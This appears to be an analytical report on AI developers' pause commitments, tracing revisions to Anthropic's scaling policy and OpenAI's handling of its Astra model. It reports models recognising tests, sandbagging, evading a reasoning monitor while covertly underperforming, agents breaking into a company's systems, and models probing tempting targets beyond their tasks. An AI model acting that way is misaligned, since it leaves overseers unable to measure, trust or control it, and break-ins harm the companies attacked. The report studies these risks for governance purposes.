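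The weakness of this argument is that nobody adopted the rule in 2020, and someone who already knows what models can do can easily pick milestones that models have passed. Some of the milestones also now seem to be poor signs of danger. A ban on any ability to act as an agent would have stopped ordinary coding assistants, and dropping it could simply reflect better knowledge. Other milestones have proved to be better signs. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems, and developers might have built stronger containment sooner if they had paused after the first escape in a toy example.

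The changes companies have actually made to their rules are better evidence of motive than hypothetical rules. If companies changed their rules only because they had learned more about the danger, some changes would make the rules stricter and others would relax them. Both kinds of change have happened. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover manipulation and misalignment. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause, which the index's reviewers call a "moving goalpost".

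So companies have been more willing to study additional dangers than to keep a promise that could stop their work. Some justified the weaker promises by pointing to competitors. They may have been sincere, since a pause may do less good if others carry on, but a competitor's behaviour is not evidence of whether the original threshold was set at the right level.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with real users. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests by showing them records of conversations and coding sessions and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The main score was how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent,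 and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than older ones from the same company.

These figures measure how well models can recognise tests when asked, not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested or act on the answer. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit, but they assume that the models answered honestly and did not check this. They also took their examples of real use from public sources, which may differ from a company's actual traffic.

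A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so its written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often this happens. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, a safety lab, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

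The main worry with a capability trigger is that a model will deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) explains that a model able to hide its abilities could stay below thresholds that would otherwise lead to restrictions or more testing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to reach particular scores on a general knowledge test, then compared the results with the models' normal scores. Models with stronger reasoning and better instruction-following were more susceptible to sandbagging.

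The researchers asked for particular scores, so the experiment shows that models can underperform on purpose but not how often they do so unprompted. That rate is much harder to measure, since a model that hides its ability successfully looks just like one that lacks it. A model that recognises a test might also cheat to get a higher score.

OpenAI's framework offers two remedies for sandbagging. Testers can find a method that draws out the model's full ability, or the company can assume a cautious upper bound on what the model would score without sandbagging. Suppose a developer has promised to pause if a model scores 50 percent on a hacking test. The model scores 30 percent, but testers find signs that it failed deliberately. If other evidence suggests its real score is between 40 and 65 percent, the developer would use 65 percent and pause.

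A low score would then no longer keep the model below the threshold. But testers have to notice the sandbagging first, and they need some results they can trust to estimate the bound. Without such results, a cautious bound could be so high that every model would set off the trigger.

### Could a rival provoke a stop?

Outsiders may want a trigger to fire, because a competitor could win customers during a pause and a hostile government might want to hold back another country's leading developer. Either could publicise a weakness in a model's safeguards, or spread the answers to a test so that a harmless model scores too high. This argument is based on incentives rather than a documented case.

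The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, which shows how much disruption an outside party can cause. The Future of Life Institute reports that the Commerce Department had the model suspended within days of its release, and that similar restrictions later affected OpenAI's Sol. The Institute does not suggest that a rival was behind the order.

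Triggers that depend on public incidents or reported weaknesses are more exposed to sabotage than those that depend on a company's own tests. If a trigger led to automatic deletion, one false report could cause the permanent loss of a model. A short pause with a quick review would limit what a saboteur could gain.

Rivals can also make a stop less likely. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that some companies' policies contain clauses on marginal risk like OpenAI's. Under such clauses, a careless company could unintentionally loosen another company's rules.

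### Defences and their limits

Outside testers have less to gain from a low score, but developers usually decide whether to invite them. OpenAI promises outside capability tests only if it decides a release warrants them, and only "when available and feasible". Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August Risk Report. Testers who hope to be invited back may also hesitate to embarrass the developer.

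Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train a model on them, whether by accident or on purpose, but it also makes the test harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues could not tell whether the questions required planning or only recalling facts. They recommend publishing one example, with dangerous details removed if necessary. Secrecy also does little to stop a model from recognising a test by its style. Li and colleagues want developers to report, alongside each test's results, how recognisable the test is.

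A fixed testing schedule prevents a developer from postponing tests until after a launch. If Google had promised to test every release, it would not have had to decide whether the Deep Think update was large enough to require testing. But testers may still meet the schedule with rushed tests instead of a serious effort.

Employees may be the only people who know that a test was run without full effort. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected breach of its framework and ask for a summary of test results, with some limits for sensitive information. Staff will use such a system only if they trust it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The Institute also urged DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai to establish and publicise whistleblower policies.

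Several kinds of evidence are harder to distort than one. For example, if a model did badly on automated research tests but employees were giving it their most difficult work, the developer would have reason to doubt the tests. However, someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and can favour whichever gives the more convenient answer. A developer can reduce this freedom by announcing beforehand which results would prove its conclusion wrong. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined did this in concrete terms.

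### From the test to the write-up

Developers have less reason to distort a result that does not force them to pause, which is part of the case for treating results as advice. But they still have some reason to, because bad results can worry customers, investors and regulators. Decision-makers also often rely on a summary of the evidence, so a developer can run the test honestly and still influence them through the write-up.

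In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had to address whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%". The survey would therefore have recorded the same result whether all 16 thought the chance was 40 percent or zero. In the earlier example, a probability of about 5 percent was enough to justify a pause, so a survey like this could not show whether to stop.

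Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked them what they meant, but did not ask people whose answers implied less risk. This could correct answers that overstated the model's capabilities while leaving in place those that understated them. The company then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and expected the company to correct the report.

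METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

The survey's title referred to a safety level from Anthropic's old policy, and its introduction told employees that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The old pause rule may therefore have influenced their answers. Anthropic then used the answers in a report under its new policy, so the weakness in the evidence remained after the pause rule was removed. METR discovered many of these problems because Anthropic shared the survey questions privately. Readers of the public report could not have checked how Anthropic had asked the questions.

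## What happened to Anthropic's commitment to pause

The pause rule that may have influenced those answers lasted 29 months, from its adoption by Anthropic on 19 September 2023 to its removal on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy by July 2026, and changes between versions had narrowed the rule before the company removed it.

### The clause and its first revision

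Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models it had in 2023, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic wrote that following the scheme implied a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could scale faster than it could meet the safety requirements for the matching level (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The "and/or" left Anthropic some choice about what to stop, and the company also reserved the right to revise the policy.

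Some employees described the clause as a firm restraint. Mowshowitz quotes an online exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear". He said that the security requirements alone could force a pause, and that Anthropic had promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define what would halt further scaling.

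Version 2.0 took effect in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how staff would decide when stronger safeguards were due. The first policy had relied on tests chosen in advance. Because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, staff now had to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. This gave them more room for judgment, but if they could not show it, the company would need stronger safeguards even if no test had found the model dangerous.

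Version 2 also provided that Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not followed the first version of its policy exactly. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but leaving out these techniques lowers scores, which makes a trigger less likely to fire. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its compliance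 better and make the policy more flexible.

### Two changes before ASL-3 applied

Anthropic narrowed the policy twice in the two months before it first activated ASL-3. In version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, it dropped the promise that Hubinger had cited, which was to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Anthropic thought this requirement added needless complexity, because dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

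Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, and in it Anthropic changed a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security measures had to stop. The earlier wording had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a government. The new wording excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all sophisticated insiders whether or not they worked for a government.

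Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without its filters, and that a trick for bypassing the filters was more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal the weights in any case. This is plausible, but theft would be harder to fix. Anthropic can repair a filter, but it could not take back weights that an insider had published, and anyone could then run the model without filters.

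Anthropic loosened the ASL-3 security standard just before it applied. Under the pause rule, failing to meet that standard could have forced the company to stop, so narrowing it also made a pause less likely. Anthropic justified the change by the nature of the threats, and did not say in its changelog whether it could have met the older wording in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) both begin with the same public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

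### The activation of May 2025

Later that month Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, although it had not established that any model had crossed the threshold. The burden of proof introduced in version 2.0 worked as its supporters would have hoped, because doubt alone was enough to trigger the safeguards.

Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024. Filters would check users' requests and the model's answers in real time, slower programs would examine conversations afterwards, and staff would respond quickly to new ways around the filters. Vetted partners could get exemptions. To protect the weights, the company planned to require several people to approve access, let computers run only approved software, and plant fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic later reported that it had been able to implement ASL-3 on its own and "at reasonable costs to the operation of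 the company".

According to The Next Web, the filters did not cover contractors' chats from the time the filters were introduced in May 2025 until April 2026, which left out 133 million chats. The pause rule was in force for about nine of those eleven months, so a binding commitment to have a safeguard did not ensure that it ran everywhere.

Anthropic's policy also set a threshold for automated AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and replaced the policy two weeks later.

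### What version 3.0 left in place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer includes a general promise to pause when the company's safeguards fall behind. An appendix lists the promises that remain, which depend on the position of Anthropic's competitors.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead: it has a highly capable model or will imminently have one | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
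| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make such an argument | To delay its own highly capable models until its protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

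"Highly capable" here means that a model has passed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would not have to delay anything if a model crossed either of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

The promises also don't cover the case where Anthropic and a careless competitor are both a few months from a highly capable model. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, because it could not show that it is far ahead and the competitor could not show that its risk is contained. This is close to the situation that worried Anthropic when it gave up the old rule.

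Anthropic itself judges whether any of these situations exists. It expects that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its "best judgment". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions, and the officer also decides how to interpret the policy. The two executives propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

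### Four more versions by July

Readers told Anthropic that parts of version 3.0 were unclear. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in other cases too. It described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. The sentence adds little that anyone could enforce, because outsiders cannot check how strongly a company has considered pausing.

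Later changes strengthened outside oversight but reduced what employees could see. In version 3.2, of 29 April, Anthropic gave the Trust power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. In version 3.4, of 8 July, it stopped promising to show the full Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees would see the full report, and the rest would get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made this change because it was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive.

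Changes to the threshold for automated research matter more, because both remaining promises to delay depend on it. Since April, a model has crossed the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. In April, "dramatically" meant to twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. In July, Anthropic added that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace it had observed without such help.

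Anthropic measures this progress as a multiple, so doubling the rate means fitting two years' growth into one. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Suppose 9-fold was the fastest yearly growth before AI helped, and AI has kept growth at that pace when it would otherwise have slowed to 3-fold. Under the April wording, this counts as a doubling, because 3 × 3 = 9. Under the July wording it does not, because growth would have to reach 81-fold.

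Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may continue, and it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. Version 3.0 had also compared progress with a past period, so the July change partly reversed the April one. Even so, in this example AI would be responsible for half the progress, and Anthropic would not have promised to delay.

### Two decisions without a rule

Anthropic limited the release of a model soon after removing the rule. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less certain that the model had become better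 at finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards.

None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy at the time concerned hacking, so the policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic used its own judgment to address a danger that the written thresholds had left out, which supports treating evaluation results as advice. But a model that far ahead of the trend probably had few equals, so the two-month delay may have hurt Anthropic less than if a competitor had been close behind.

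In August Anthropic decided to continue. It published its second Risk Report on the 14th and, according to The Next Web, raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's position, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, was that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in the Risk Report were followed. Days later OpenAI paused some of its work.

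Anthropic's conclusion depends on whether its safeguards work as described. The gap in the weapons filters involves a different danger, but it is a good reason to ask for proof that a safeguard is running before relying on it. The new policy also sets no standard for misalignment that Anthropic must meet to continue, so outsiders could not call the decision a breach, even if they thought it unwise.

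### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change openly, before it had to break the rule, but thinks it still broke promises people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

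Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy, which he calls "obviously unworkable" for a company with its aims, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz worries that other developers will now be less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and that governments and rival labs will find Anthropic harder to trust.

Anthropic had the right to revise the policy, but its employees had encouraged people to expect more than the text guaranteed. Hubinger has since explained that he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Sam Bowman, another employee, said Anthropic had misjudged what the political environment would be like by 2026. But even Williams and Freund, who think dropping the promise was the best choice available, describe the first version as a commitment to pause.

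A broader group of critics signed the Center for AI Safety's statement of 18 November 2026, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers separately cite the decision to drop the pause. The signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so their signatures are not a judgment on the pause rule in particular.

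Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause when it saw that the commitment would become hard to keep. ASL-3 had been manageable, but the company thought it probably could not meet the higher levels alone, and it rewrote the policy before reaching them. Critics say Anthropic dropped the promise once keeping it became difficult, which puts the change slightly too late.

In its defence, Anthropic mostly cites what the rule achieved before 2026. It credits the rule with the weapons filters and points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The early activation of ASL-3 is good evidence that the rule affected the company's behaviour, but the rule never caused a pause. Habryka had set up a prediction market on whether it would, and after the rewrite the market's estimate was close to zero.

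Anthropic might also have built the safeguards without the threat of a pause. It met its public goal for testing its weapons filters almost three months early, although it had started with only "moderate confidence" of success and missing the goal would not have stopped any other work. Mowshowitz, who at first doubted the value of Risk Reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because the company disclosed alarming information that it could have kept to itself.

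The record supports critics who say the commitment was not durable. The commitment lasted while Anthropic could meet it without undue burden. Before it could force a halt, the company dropped the duty to define the next level, narrowed the security standard and finally removed the promise to pause. Each change had a reasonable justification, but a company that can amend its own rule can usually find a justification for doing so.

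### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay that its policy did not appear to require. The company pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

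*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes Amodei describing two other delays. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its own use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. It was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build models to safety and security work. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he thinks the industry needs to slow down.

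These delays are the best evidence so far that Anthropic will slow down without a binding rule, but they are weak evidence that it would accept a serious loss. According to Nolan, its shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much harm. The company was also under pressure, since more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, but outsiders cannot check that condition.

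Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had already credited the company with taking bold stands, sometimes at substantial cost, but doubted that this was enough. After the rewrite, he promised to admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself. A six-week pause during which the share price rose does not clearly meet that condition. Anthropic could face a harder test in January if the safeguards are still not ready and a competitor has released a stronger model.

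## What OpenAI did when Astra reached its top threshold

When its model Astra approached the company's top threshold for hacking in August 2026, OpenAI still had a written commitment to halt. It stopped some work, continued other work, and released the model within a month. Whether this honoured the commitment depends largely on wording that OpenAI changed the year before.

### Two versions of the halt clause

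Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI planned to rate each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. It could keep developing a model only if the rating with safeguards was "high" or below, although work that made the model safer could continue. If OpenAI expected a model to become "critical", it had to have enough safeguards in place by the time the model reached that level.

The 2023 document includes a worked example that resembles what later happened. In the example, staff discover a better way of prompting and forecast that a model still in training will reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months. The chief executive agrees, and OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards can hold the risk at "high". An outside auditor checks the safeguards before training resumes, if OpenAI can find a qualified one. The document also describes pausing as a last resort.

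In the 2025 version, OpenAI judges a model's abilities and its safeguards separately. If a model reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On its own, this wording lets OpenAI end the halt once it has specified those measures, even if it has not yet put them in place. Another passage partly addresses this by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

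Neither passage explains what a Critical standard contains. The framework has an appendix of example safeguards for the High level but no equivalent for Critical. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra arrived.

A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. The 2023 version of the first condition required exploits "across all software projects", which almost no model could achieve. The 2025 revision made the threshold easier to reach, but it also made the response less demanding.

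### From the break-in to the release

The slowdown began before anyone at OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, a test in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week after it happened. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part, but Astra did not. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but they refused to help, so it used an open-source Chinese model instead.

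OpenAI restricted what its models could do in research clusters and paused some frontier training for two weeks. In the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that he spoke a few days before the company announced its doubts about Astra.

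Those doubts came from several days of tests and expert assessments. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, which included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the weights. According to a White House official quoted by Axios, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

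On 18 August OpenAI publicly described the two-week training pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the pause the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety concerns. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs remained on hold longer. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The model went on sale two days later as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning.

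### How strong was the evidence?

Astra's best-known result is its perfect score on ExploitBench, which it achieved even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and awards partial credit for steps towards making the engine run an attacker's code.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of why the score may be inflated. On one task, Astra received a description of a 2023 flaw and failed to build a working exploit for it. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used that to run its code. A binding trigger tied to this score would have fired partly because of what Astra remembered.

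The 20 newer flaws avoided this problem because they became public after Astra's training data cutoff. Astra still achieved code execution far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing much less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's expert assessments came closer to the wording of the threshold. Staff gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke through a browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a test on a well-protected operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

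Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have used these results to argue that Astra fell short of the threshold. The first condition refers to "many" hardened systems, while the company's expert assessments describe success against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI instead concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, which is some evidence against the worry that a developer required to halt will always skew its findings. But it announced that conclusion together with its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient, so by then the finding no longer threatened the release. OpenAI's 7 August statement is better evidence of candour,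 because the company admitted its doubts while much of the work on safeguards was unfinished.

### Astra's release terms and safeguards

OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted its hacking abilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could do defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but could not create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced features first. According to Forlini, these testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI would not name the organisations.

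Other vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, reported in the system card, standard Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests to create a demonstration exploit, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access completed 92 percent. Much of the protection therefore depends on OpenAI giving that access to the right people and on those people keeping their accounts secure.

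Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the filters that surround the model in normal use. Four outside companies tested Astra with its filters and found no bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new tricks that produced help with exploits, and it added countermeasures.

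OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. It placed tempting targets in the infrastructure around the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to reach them in 56 percent of tests, but Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that never failing such tests does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

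Researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a programming test, the monitor caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it could do so.

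The researchers had instructed Astra to hide, so these experiments do not show that it hides anything without being told to. The results still weaken the case for the release, because OpenAI listed monitoring among its main safeguards. They also make sandbagging a more practical worry for later thresholds.

### Did OpenAI follow its halt clause?

On the most literal reading, the clause applies once a model has reached Critical. OpenAI announced that finding on 1 September, after it had strengthened its controls and judged them sufficient, so the clause would never have required a halt. This reading makes the clause nearly useless, because a company could keep working while it gathered evidence, then announce the finding once its safeguards were ready.

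It also fits poorly with the rest of the framework, which calls for additional safeguards during development when the company only forecasts that a model will reach Critical. OpenAI acted on doubt alone when it paused some Astra work on 7 August. Axios described that slowdown as required by the framework, and Fortune wrote that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at this threshold.

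If the clause did apply from 7 August, the dispute is over what OpenAI had to stop. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued throughout, under the new controls. Read strictly, "halt further development" rules out any training that could make the model more capable. On a more lenient reading, OpenAI had arguably "specified" the safeguards by listing its new controls on the same day as its doubts, so work that complied with them could continue.

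The lenient reading is defensible, but it requires those controls to meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI has not published one. The public has descriptions of the controls and a summary of OpenAI's internal Safeguards Report. Outsiders can see that OpenAI did a great deal of security work, but they have no agreed standard for judging whether it was enough.

OpenAI can therefore plausibly claim to have followed the text, but it did not halt development in the ordinary sense. The 2023 rule would have been harder to satisfy. It would have allowed only safety work to continue until OpenAI was confident that safeguards would keep the risk at "high" or below, and it would have required a rating of "medium" for release. OpenAI no longer gives its models such ratings, so no one can say whether Astra would have qualified.

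Some outsiders had expected a much stronger response at this level. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, takes Critical to mean that a company should stop training, ideally roll back to an earlier version and, if necessary, delete the model. The framework itself does not require rollback or deletion. The model OpenAI deactivated was the unreleased one that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

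### How much did the evaluation matter?

OpenAI's explanations have differed in emphasis. On 18 August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Two weeks later, a spokesperson told reporters that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company had then taken extra time to make the release safe. Both statements can be true, since the first is about safeguards and the second is about a delay.

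| What OpenAI stopped or delayed | For how long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the break-in; work resumed case by case | The break-in |
| Some frontier training, including some of Astra's | Two weeks | Mostly the break-in |
| Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls | From 7 August; work resumed as it met the controls | The evaluation |
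| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Both |
| Astra's release | A few weeks, until 3 September | Both |

OpenAI paused training for two weeks mainly because of the break-in. In its September account, OpenAI says the pause came after the break-in and was meant to strengthen the infrastructure used for training. In its August account, however, it describes the pause as a response to both the break-in and the finding about Astra. OpenAI did not publish the exact dates of the pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether the finding extended it.

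The evaluation had a clearer effect on work with Astra itself. Because of it, OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to all Astra workloads, and a "significant number" of those workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI also monitored Astra more widely than its other models. Without the evaluation, OpenAI would have had much less reason to treat Astra differently from GPT-5.6 Sol.

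However, OpenAI was already slowing down when the result arrived. Staff were rebuilding the research environment, and the public had just learned what the company's agents could do. Stopping some Astra work was therefore less disruptive and easier to defend than it would have been in a normal month. Astra's case is good evidence that a threshold can shape a company's response to a crisis, but much weaker evidence that the same threshold would stop work when nothing had gone wrong.

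### Who decided how long the pause lasted?

The framework set no minimum length for a halt and no test for ending one. OpenAI wrote the new security requirements while the work was on hold, then decided which workloads met them. It restarted the largest run once those requirements were in place. For the release, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

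The length of the pause was therefore up to OpenAI. It tied the restart to finished security work rather than to a date, as supporters of a default pause recommend. But OpenAI set the conditions itself, judged whether it had met them, and stood to gain from a quick restart. Outside testers contributed evidence on Astra's abilities and safeguards, but OpenAI did not give them a veto.

It is also hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up. The company wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. A delay of a few weeks is a sacrifice in a fast-moving market, but a much smaller one than the open-ended pause Anthropic feared when it dropped its own rule. Axios wrote in August that both companies were slowing or limiting some of their work, "but neither is stopping".

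The written rule still made a difference. Because OpenAI had publicly defined the Critical level, journalists and officials could check its announcement of 7 August against a published definition. Without the framework, the company could have described the same results as strong progress in cybersecurity and said nothing about a threshold.

Good judgment also depends on who exercises it. The 2023 framework assigned a dedicated Preparedness team to run evaluations and warn the company's leaders about rising risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded this team in July, weeks before the finding about Astra. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

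### The framework after Astra

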